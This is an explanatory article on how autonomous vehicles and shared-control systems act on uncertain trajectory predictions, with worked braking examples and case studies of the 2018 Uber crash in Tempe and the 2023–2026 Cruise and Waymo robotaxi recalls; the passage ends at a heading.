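# Acting on uncertain predictions in planning and shared control

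## How a decision layer uses predictions, and what a confident error does to it

A self-driving car has to move before it is clear where the van in the next lane is going, and a robot arm that helps someone drink has to start moving before it is clear which cup they want. Both rely on forecasts that are sometimes wrong. Many forecasting methods also give some indication of how uncertain their forecasts are. Engineers have to decide what the machine should do with that indication, and consider how much harm follows when it is missing or false. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues, 2021) attributes two deaths partly to driving software that treated uncertain perception as certain.

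### From sensing to decision

The software in a typical automated car forms a chain, as McAllister, Gal and colleagues described in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017). Perception components turn raw sensor data into a picture of the scene, with objects, their types and their positions. From that picture, the predictor estimates what people, vehicles and objects will do next. The decision layer then chooses an action. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) divides the chain into four parts because it separates planning a motion from the control software that carries it out. The prediction horizon, meaning how far ahead the forecast reaches, is short. McAllister and colleagues put it at about 3.3 seconds for a car moving at 30 metres per second with a laser sensor range of roughly 100 metres.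 Other work uses horizons of six or eight seconds.

An error early in the chain carries through to later components. McAllister and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical intersection, where an oncoming car is about to turn across the automated car's path. The perception component detects the oncoming car but misses both its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. If perception passes on only its most likely labels, the predictor receives no sign of a turn and the planner drives into the intersection. If perception makes the same mistake but passes on probabilities, the forecast still includes some chance of a turn, and the planner can slow down.

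A decision layer can either drive the machine itself, as a planner does, or share control with a human. A planner has to choose some motion at every moment. In shared control, a human and an automated system both influence the same machine at the same time. In parallel autonomy, one form of shared control, the human drives and the automation monitors, intervening only to prevent harm. Huang, McGill and colleagues (2019) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Driver Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections* that such a layer also needs to predict its own driver, since it has to weigh the danger of the driver's present course against the danger of interfering. The design in *Parallel autonomy in automated vehicles* (Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, 2017) departs from the driver's input as little as its safety constraints allow. A bad prediction leads a planner into trouble or makes it stop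 unnecessarily. In parallel autonomy, it can cause the system to leave a driver without help or to override a driver who was right.

### Forms of uncertainty, and what each loses

The simplest form of prediction is a single best guess of each vehicle's path, with no measure of uncertainty. Worse than the missing uncertainty, the predicted path can be one that no driver would take. Suppose a driver reaches a T-junction, where the road ends at a wall, and is equally likely to turn left or right. Put the left turn's end point at +10 metres and the right turn's at −10. A predictor that always answers +10 is exactly right half the time and 20 metres off the other half, so its average squared error is 200. Always answering 0 is 10 metres off every time, which reduces the average squared error to 100. Training that minimises squared error therefore favours 0, a path into the wall. *Rethinking Aleatoric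 and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) gives the general result that, under squared error, the best single answer is the mean of one's beliefs.

Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues at Uber found the same thing in a network trained on real traffic. In *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), they used 240 hours of driving data from Pittsburgh and Phoenix to compare networks that output one path with networks that output several. At an intersection where a vehicle might go straight or turn right, the one-path network predicted roughly the average of the two paths.

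A probability distribution around the predicted path captures small variations, such as how wide a driver takes a bend, but it still averages the two turns at the T-junction. A bell curve fitted to that junction is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 10 metres, so its density is about 1.6 times higher at the wall than at either of the turns drivers make. A grid that gives the chance of each patch of road being occupied can show both turns. However, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that such a grid loses the identity of the objects, which planners need for applying right-of-way rules and reasoning about how others will react.

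A multimodal prediction gives several distinct futures, each with a probability. Cui and colleagues found that predicting three paths instead of one cut the average error at six seconds from 4.14 metres to about 2.3. The comparison somewhat favours the three-path network, since they scored only the closest of the paths to which it gave a reasonable probability. With another training method, networks that could output up to four paths did no better than the one-path network because only one path was ever any good, a problem known as mode collapse. A planner that receives three futures also has no protection against a fourth that the predictor left out.

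Another option is to predict a region meant to contain the true position with a chosen frequency, say 95%. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) builds such a region for each step of the horizon with conformal prediction, which sizes the region from the predictor's past errors. The planner cannot tell from the region which positions inside it are likely. The chosen frequency is also an average over situations, so the region can miss the true position more often in difficult ones.

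Finally, a separate confidence score can accompany the prediction. Huang and colleagues trained a second network to estimate how far off their predictor would be at each point up to three seconds ahead. Such a score can show that the predicted path may be wrong, but not where the car might go instead. The score is also a prediction and can be wrong. Among the cases where both of their forecasting methods missed by more than 2.54 metres, it underestimated the error 18% of the time.

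### Calibration, and two kinds of uncertainty

A stated probability is useful to a decision layer only if it is calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. To check calibration, Cui and colleagues grouped their predicted futures by stated probability and counted how often each group contained the future closest to what happened. These frequencies matched the stated probabilities well. Ivanovic and colleagues use a standard test for predictions given as a two-dimensional bell curve. The true position should fall within one standard deviation about 39% of the time, within two 86%, and within three 99%. Lower figures mean that the predictor is overconfident.

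According to *Trends in Motion Prediction*, current predictors often overstate their uncertainty in familiar scenes and understate it in novel, complex or interactive ones. The two errors can partly cancel in an overall score, so a predictor that looks well calibrated on average can still be badly calibrated where it matters.

Researchers also divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the situation itself, such as a driver who may turn or go straight. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the predictor has learned, as when a car meets a construction site unlike anything in its training data. Researchers usually say that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. The distinction is appealing in practice because the two kinds call for different responses. If a driver may go either way, a planner can keep its distance and wait. If the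 scene is unlike the training data, the predicted probabilities are themselves suspect, and the better course may be a fallback, an action reserved for when the normal plan is unreliable, such as pulling over or handing control to a human.

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than it sounds. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, points out that measuring something extra can shrink aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a driver's choice looks random until a camera picks up the indicator. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some epistemic uncertainty remains however much more data of the same kind is collected, but disappears after a single observation of a different kind. Bickford Smith and colleagues complain that researchers use each of the two words for several different mathematical quantities. They would start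 from the decision and its consequences instead, which is more useful for a choice such as whether to brake.

### A braking decision

An automated car is driving beside a cyclist who may swerve into its lane. On an invented scale, a collision is a loss of 1,000 and braking is a loss of 5, whether or not it was needed. For simplicity, this example assumes that braking always prevents the collision. Bickford Smith and colleagues start from the rule of choosing the action with the lowest average loss over the possible outcomes. If *p* is the probability of a collision when the car drives on, driving on has an average loss of 1,000*p* and braking has a loss of 5. Braking is therefore the better choice when *p* exceeds 0.005, or one chance in 200.

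Now suppose the true risk is 0.02 but the predictor outputs 0.001. At the predicted risk, driving on has an expected cost of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 and braking costs 5, so the layer drives on. At the true risk, driving on has an expected cost of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, which is more than the 5 for braking. The layer applied its rule correctly, but to a wrong prediction. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that an action can be optimal under one's beliefs even when those beliefs are far from reality.

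The report of 0.001 is a confident error, meaning a wrong prediction that carries little stated uncertainty or whose uncertainty never reaches the decision layer. These are two different faults, and a third can produce the same outcome without a confident error.

**The predictor's output gives no sign that it is wrong.** Novel scenes are one cause of this, the case described above, and ordinary training is another. Ivanovic and colleagues explain that the usual training objective rewards a predictor for the probability it places on the path that actually occurred, so the reward is highest when the predictor puts all its probability on exactly that path. Testing may not reveal the problem. If one in a hundred of the situations with a predicted risk of 0.001 actually has a risk of 0.02, the average risk is still only about 0.0012, and a calibration check would need a very large number of cases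 to tell that from 0.001.

**The predictor or the perception system has the information, and the software drops it.** Here a component computes a risk of 0.02 but passes only the most likely outcome, "the cyclist continues straight", to the next component. Ivanovic and colleagues describe this as typical of the connection between perception and prediction. Many tracking programs compute the uncertainty in an object's position but pass only the position to the predictor. Passing the uncertainty along as well was not enough to fix the problem. The predictor's stated uncertainty stayed the same until Ivanovic and colleagues also changed the training objective to penalise overconfidence. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most automated vehicles still operate without capturing the uncertainty around them, but the papers they cite for this date from 2019 and 2022 and may not describe the newest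 vehicles.

**The layer receives a correct prediction but responds too weakly.** It might receive 0.02 when an engineer has set the braking threshold at 0.05 to limit false alarms, so the car drives on, at the same expected cost of 20. Or it might ease off the accelerator when only hard braking would help. A better predictor would not change the response in either case.

### Why not brake at every doubt

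The opposite error, overstating the risk, does much less harm. Suppose the true risk is 0.001 but the predictor reports 0.05. The layer compares an apparent expected loss of 50 for driving on with a loss of 5 for braking, so it brakes. The true expected loss of driving on was only 1, so the error adds 4, compared with 15 in the earlier case. Needless braking can never add more than 5, whereas failing to brake can add as much as 995. Designers who have to choose which way a predictor should err therefore have a clear reason to prefer overstated risk.

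However, this compares one error of each kind, and the two may not be equally common. Four needless brakings waste 16, slightly more than one missed braking. Most moments on the road are safe, so a layer that brakes at every doubt will make the smaller error repeatedly. Over 10,000 moments with a true risk of one in 100,000 each, driving on has a total expected loss of 100, while braking every time has one of 50,000. McAllister and colleagues note that a car optimised only for avoiding collisions would never move. They also note that three to ten seconds ahead, a forecast that ignores how other road users react to the car can put some probability of an obstacle on every part of the road, which leaves a strict planner nowhere to go.

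Shah and colleagues measured something close to this in simulation. They multiplied a predictor's stated uncertainty, expressed as covariance (the square of the spread), by as much as five before passing it to the planner. The planner's overall score, which combines progress, comfort and safety, fell from 0.73 to 0.64. The extra caution did not visibly improve safety either. The average time to collision fell from 3.19 seconds to 2.04, although one would expect more caution to raise it. The margins of error are wide enough that the drop may be chance.

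On a real road, needless braking also has consequences that the figure of 5 may leave out. The car behind may hit a vehicle that brakes hard for no visible reason. After repeated false alarms, a driver may switch the system off, if that is possible, and it then can't help when the danger is real. Counting such effects raises the penalty for braking, and with it the risk above which the layer should brake. If the penalty is 20, that threshold is 0.02, and braking for the cyclist is about as good as not braking.

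## The Uber test vehicle crash in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental sensors and driving software. The software was driving, and an Uber employee, the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The road was dry and lit by street lights, and the car was travelling at about the speed limit of 45 mph (20 metres per second).

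The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its supporting *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the software. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead, and the software reported no sensor failure during the trip. The software tracked her as an object until the impact, but it never labelled her a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

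### The last 5.6 seconds

The software could label an object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. The car was in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was walking towards that lane from the central median on the car's left. The table follows the NTSB's timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; clear of the car | Continued at 44 mph |
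| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, a laser sensor) | Standing still, clear of the car | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, clear of the car | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Continued at 45 mph |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between standing still and the lane to the left | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, clear of the car | Continued |
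| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | Continued |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her to the right; 44 mph, slowing slightly for a turn further on |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second; 43 mph |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown; 40 mph |
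| 0.02 | Unchanged | Unchanged | The operator turned the wheel, which switched the software off; 39 mph |

### How doubt became a series of definite paths

The software predicted an object's path from a typical goal for its label and its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. For example, the goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. When an object's label changed, the software discarded the history, leaving only its current position. A single position gives no speed or direction, so after almost every change the software predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. The software gave no goal to an object labelled "other" and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

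The discarded information included Herzberg's speed, which the predictor needed. The radar had estimated it 5.6 seconds before impact. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object whose speed it could not determine. When a label lasted briefly, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software used the goal for a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The prediction that finally triggered the emergency also seems to have been wrong about her direction. The software normally gave a newly labelled bicycle the goal of riding along its lane, and by then she was in the car's lane.

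A label that changes several times in about a second is a sign that the classification is uncertain. The software discarded this information and at each moment gave the planner predictions based on a single label, with no indication that they were uncertain. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, none of these predictions put Herzberg in the car's path. The predictor could generate several paths for one object, but it based them all on the current label, so none showed a person walking across the road.

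Consistently labelling her as a pedestrian might have been enough to save her. According to the NTSB's final report, the software could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks but never gave them the goal of crossing there. It could therefore predict such a crossing only from their measured motion, and only while the label stayed the same. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a wider gap, in which the software could recognise pedestrians only near a crosswalk. Uber could have foreseen the need to predict crossings elsewhere, because its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks.

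### Action suppression

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The delay also gave the operator time to take over. The operator received no alert when this second began, contrary to a report in IEEE Spectrum.

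Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. That was a reasonable concern. In 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier recorded crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, another vehicle had run into the back of an Uber test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

After that second, the software braked at its permitted maximum only if this would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, leaving the operator to respond. It would not brake hard merely to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

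The one-second delay made this rule worse. A situation counted as an emergency only if it already required harder braking than the software allowed. After another second of travel, it would require even harder braking, unless the obstacle had moved, the alarm had been false or the car had found a path around it. In Tempe, the recorded speeds imply that stopping before the point of impact required a deceleration of about 9 metres per second squared when action suppression began, roughly the most the road surface allowed. One second later, it required more than 45 metres per second squared.

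However, removing the delay alone would have achieved little. Under the software's limits, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Without the delay, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. To avoid her, the software would have had to recognise the danger earlier.

### When braking would still have worked

According to the NTSB, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, travelling at 20 metres per second. Braking at the software's limits, it would travel about 26 metres and slow to about 15 metres per second while its deceleration built up to 7 metres per second squared. It would then need another 15² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres to stop, or 42 metres in total. The car was 42 metres away about 2.3 seconds before the crash. Until then, the software could have stopped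 it without exceeding its limits, and so without triggering action suppression.

More ordinary braking, at half that strength, would have needed about 64 metres. It would have had to start about 3.4 seconds before the impact, more than two seconds after the first detection.

The car could probably have avoided the collision even without stopping. Braking at only 2 metres per second squared from 3.9 seconds before impact would have delayed its arrival by a full second, and in that time Herzberg would have walked nearly two metres further.

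### What a planner could have done with her motion

The pedestrian's measured motion was enough to predict the collision 3.9 seconds before impact. At first detection she was about 3 metres from the edge of the median. After 1.7 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, about 6 metres from that edge according to the NTSB's road measurements. Her speed was therefore about 1.8 metres per second. At that speed, she would be 6 + 1.8 × 3.9 ≈ 13 metres from the median when the car arrived, which was inside the car's lane, about 10 to 14 metres from the median.

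Two positions give only a rough estimate of her motion, and a person can stop or turn back. But a planner that extended her motion in a straight line would have predicted that she would be in front of the car, and the car still had room to brake normally. The planner would not have needed to identify her as a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else.

Keeping several possible labels would have helped in a different way. Suppose the predictor had given a 60% chance to a vehicle staying in the left lane, 38% to a stationary object and 2% to a person walking into the car's path. A planner that receives only the most likely path, which is harmless, would drive on. Given all three possibilities, it should brake under the invented numbers from the cyclist example, which make braking worthwhile once the risk of a collision exceeds 0.5%. As Herzberg kept moving sideways, the first two possibilities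 would also have become less likely.

*Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on conflicting goals in automated vehicles, likewise argues that the car lacked a robust strategy for resolving uncertainty. Because there were no other cars on the road, the car could probably have slowed down safely to gain time. The paper warns that slowing down would not be safe in every crash.

The evidence that these changes improve driving in general is weaker than the case for them in Tempe. Shah and colleagues got better driving scores in simulation from a predictor designed to use label probabilities, but their test scenes did not include those probabilities. Keeping track of an object whose appearance changes also remains a research problem. *UCON* (2026), a navigation system for mobile robots, links new detections to an object's earlier track. Its developers report fewer identity switches in real-world tests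 that each lasted about four minutes and involved three pedestrians.

### Two backups that failed

Uber relied on the operator to intervene when the software made a mistake. About six seconds before the impact, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. According to records from the streaming services, the phone had been playing a television show throughout the trip. She had spent 34% of the driving time on public roads looking down at the same place.

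An attentive driver would probably have had enough time to stop. The NTSB estimates that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. If anything, this estimate is low. The NTSB subtracts the 2.1 seconds needed for a full stop from the time to impact, but a braking car covers less ground in 2.1 seconds than one that keeps its speed. At full braking, the car could stop in about 22 metres, so a driver who first saw Herzberg 3.9 seconds before impact could have waited about 2.6 seconds before braking, rather than the 1.9 seconds the NTSB calculated.

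Uber had good reason to expect lapses like this one. People watch a machine less closely as it becomes more reliable, a problem known as automation complacency, and the operator had already completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Even so, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the 11 months to February 2018. Action suppression relied on an operator in these conditions to notice a hazard and respond within a second, without an alert.

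The car's second backup was Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The brakes also had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands from the two systems. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet cited another reason from the NTSB's preliminary report, which was to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

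Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to get past. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. These results come from the manufacturer and assume ideal sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy and a standard XC90. That car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

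### Uber's changes and the NTSB's verdict

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then, the software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian intended to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had also removed action suppression and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It let braking build up four times as fast and kept Volvo's warning and braking systems on. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime when the person behind the wheel looked away for several seconds.

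Uber reported that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms. This is encouraging, but it comes from slow driving on one short loop, so it is weak evidence about false alarms on the 45 mph roads where Uber had tested before.

The company also ran the sensor data from the crash through its software of September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and predicted that she would cross in front of the car. In the simulation, the car began braking more than 4 seconds before that time and avoided the crash. This result fits the braking distances calculated above. However, Uber ran the simulation itself, on a case its engineers already knew. The NTSB also notes that the new version included other changes, so the simulation can't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the tracking history.

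The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of protection against automation complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Two further factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing. The NTSB does not assign legal blame. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil case out of court (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*).

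The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention the software, but in separate findings the NTSB criticised Uber for failing to manage the software's known limits and said that the braking rule increased the risk. The NTSB emphasised the operator and Uber's management because it reasoned that an experimental system will make mistakes, so safety during testing depends on what the company puts in place to catch them. The prediction error still mattered, because a correct prediction by 3.4 seconds before the impact would have left room for an ordinary stop, even with the operator looking at her phone.

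## Robotaxi collisions and recalls, 2023 to 2026

The car in Tempe was a test vehicle with an employee behind the wheel. By 2023, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise and Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo were running robotaxis on American streets with nobody in the driver's seat, so no one on board could step in when a prediction was wrong. A company that finds a safety defect in its driving software files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The recalled cars seldom go back to a workshop. Cruise and Waymo owned every affected car, and they instead sent out new software or restricted where the cars could drive.

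The companies write these reports themselves, usually in a few pages that cover what the car did and what has changed since. None of the reports discussed below gives the probability the software assigned to any outcome, the alternatives it generated, or the level of risk at which it would have braked. Both companies either left the field for the cause of the defect on NHTSA's form empty or entered "NR", for "not reported". A reader can usually work out whether the software had recognised the hazard, and sometimes whether it had evidence that it failed to use. But a reader can only guess how confident the software was when it made the mistake, so calling any of these events a confident error involves some inference.

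### A hidden bus section and a hidden police officer

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the bus pulled out from a stop ahead of the car, which could see both sections at first. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one, and the bus soon slowed down. The software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late. The car hit the bus at about 10 mph, damaging the car's front fender but injuring nobody, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*.

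The software's main error seems to have been disregarding information it had. Its sensors could measure the rear section slowing, and because the two sections are joined, this was also evidence about the front. The software instead relied on its estimate of the front, which it could not see. It may also have assigned too little uncertainty to that estimate, but Cruise published nothing on this.

A small delay was enough to cause the collision. If the bus had almost stopped by the time of impact, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared would have needed only about 1.4 metres more to stop from 10 mph. At half that deceleration, it would have needed about 3 metres.

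In May 2026, a Waymo car was in a collision after following an officer's directions at an intersection and then losing sight of the officer, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises Waymo's recall report, gives more detail. The officer had signalled the car to stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection appeared clear, and the car drove forward into a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction.

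An officer's order to stop remains in force when a truck passes in front of the officer. The Waymo car's software apparently dropped the order too soon, much as Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. The Cruise car had instead relied too long on an old estimate. A fixed rule for how long to remember hidden things would not have prevented both collisions, because a bus can change speed within a second, whereas an officer's instruction usually stands until the officer gives another. A predictor needs to account for how quickly each kind of information goes out of date and increase its uncertainty accordingly.

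### One towed pickup, two collisions

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a center turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with part of the pickup sticking out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car coming from behind in that lane struck the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

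In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo attributes the defect to an incorrect prediction of how a vehicle towed at an angle will move. The towed pickup's rearmost axle was steered sharply to one side, so it stayed at an angle and never lined up behind the tow truck. Waymo does not say what path its software predicted, but the software may have expected the pickup to swing in behind the tow truck and clear the lane, as a towed vehicle normally would.

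Of the events in these recalls, this one comes closest to a predictor being wrong without any indication of it. The cars evidently detected something, since Waymo describes a fault in predicting the pickup's motion and doesn't mention a failure to see it. The towing arrangement was also unusual enough to lie outside most training data, and current predictors tend to understate their uncertainty in such cases. But the error lasted long enough to be noticeable, because the pickup kept failing to move as a towed vehicle should. Comparing the last few seconds of predictions with its actual motion might have exposed the problem.

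The second collision needs a separate explanation, because two careful human drivers would be unlikely to make the same rare mistake within minutes of each other. If each driver misjudges one towed vehicle in 1,000 because of independent slips, such as a glance away from the road, two drivers who meet the same towed vehicle will both misjudge it about once in a million times.

Now suppose that a fleet's software also misjudges one towed vehicle in 1,000, but it always fails on one towing arrangement and never on the others. When one car misjudges a vehicle, the next car to meet it does too, so their errors are correlated. Both cars misjudge one towed vehicle in 1,000, a thousand times as often as the independent drivers do.

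A correlated error also makes a calibrated probability misleading. A stated risk of 1 in 1,000 would be correct on average over all towed vehicles and would pass a calibration check, but a collision was almost certain for the second car approaching that pickup. The first collision should have changed the estimate, but Waymo mentions no warning from the first car to the rest of the fleet.

Real cars never see exactly the same scene, and how often an error repeats depends on what triggers it. The pickup was at an angle for every car that came up behind it. Cruise's bus error depended on the car's position and speed, and on the bus slowing within a few seconds of its front section disappearing from view. Cruise found no other collision with this cause, although its cars met such buses every day and had driven over a million driverless miles.

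An advantage of identical software is that once engineers understand a fault, they can fix it in every car with one correction. Cruise updated its 300 affected systems within two days of the bus collision. Waymo finished updating its 444 about a month after the pickup collisions.

### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

Cruise's most serious accident happened in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal on the far side of an intersection. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped on top of her, and then dragged her as it pulled over.

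Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to review the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in Exponent's published review and a law firm's report on Cruise's conduct. The times below are measured from the Cruise car's impact.

| Seconds from impact | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the pedestrian will cross the car's lane; the car keeps accelerating | About 6 mph |
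| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane and walks into the Nissan's | About 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision | Still accelerating |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, then picks her up only intermittently | About the same |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.41 | The software's collision checker predicts an impact | Slightly faster |
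| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her; the software classifies this as a side impact | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres | 0 |

The software made its first error before either collision. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, it had predicted paths for them that could meet, but it did not use this information because it did not consider a collision between two other road users. The robotaxi did not brake in response to the Nissan's impact either, although its camera recorded it.

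When the pedestrian was hit in the next lane, the Cruise car was about 23 metres from the place where it would hit her. At a fairly moderate braking rate of 3.5 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in about 9 metres. No predictor could have determined where she would land, but a planner could have decided to brake using only the information that a person had just been hit in the next lane and could end up almost anywhere nearby.

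Cruise later wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". But according to Koopman's account of Exponent's findings, the car would have avoided hitting her if it had braked when she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, although a human driver could not have reacted that fast. Exponent also acknowledged that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved in this kind of situation. In its recall report, Cruise says the car "braked aggressively", but Koopman notes that it braked harder than about 5 metres per second squared only after the impact.

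Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was still walking across its lane. The car correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived, but the higher speed left less time to respond when something else went wrong.

#### Choosing to pull over

A minimal risk condition is a stable stopped state that an automated car seeks after a fault or a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this state need not carry the lowest risk available. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its software chose between staying put and pulling over out of traffic based on estimates of who was involved in the collision, where the impact was and how severe it was. In the collision the report describes, a pedestrian was in front of and under the car, but the software classified the collision as a side impact and so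 chose to pull over.

The poor view was one reason for the wrong estimate. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* quotes Exponent's finding that just before impact, only the pedestrian's raised leg was visible to the lidar sensors used for tracking. A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map did not show this, so the software tried to move it there.

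Other evidence suggested that a person was under the car. The software had tracked a pedestrian a few seconds earlier and lost her. It had also braked for an unidentified object in case the object was a vulnerable road user. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. This case combines two of the failures from the first section. The software's estimate of the collision was wrong, with no published sign that the software treated it as doubtful, and the software did not use evidence that should have cast doubt on that estimate.

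On the invented scale from the cyclist example, suppose that staying in the lane is a loss of 5, because the car blocks traffic and someone may run into it, and that pulling over is a loss of 1,000 if a person is underneath. Pulling over is then the worse choice once the probability that a person is underneath exceeds 0.5%. The car had just lost track of a pedestrian and then hit an object that might have been one, so no reasonable estimate would have been below 0.5%, and the car should have stayed in its lane.

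The car could also have obtained more information by waiting a few seconds after it stopped, because someone watching the video could have told it to stay where it was. Instead, it started moving again after a twentieth of a second. Remote assistance staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it had already begun to pull over. Koopman recommends a brief wait of this kind after any detected collision. The dragging ended because her body made a front wheel spin. The software detected the abnormal motion from wheel speeds, without identifying the cause, and brought the car to a gradual stop. Without that check, which did not depend on recognising a person, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

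Stopping can also cause harm, especially when many cars use the same fallback at once and block a city's streets. Before the accident, San Francisco had criticised Cruise over stranded cars that blocked streets and emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the decision to pull over so quickly. Waymo's cars caused the same problem on a larger scale in December 2025, when they halted in traffic during widespread power cuts in San Francisco and caused gridlock, as IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis* recounts.

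Cruise recalled 950 driverless systems and wrote new collision software, which it says would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. When it filed the recall report in November 2023, it had installed the software only in its supervised test fleet. It planned to update the driverless fleet, which was not operating at the time, before returning it to the road. The update corrects the response to a collision the engineers now know about, but any rule for choosing between stopping and pulling over will still depend on an estimate of what has just happened.

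### Flood water and school buses

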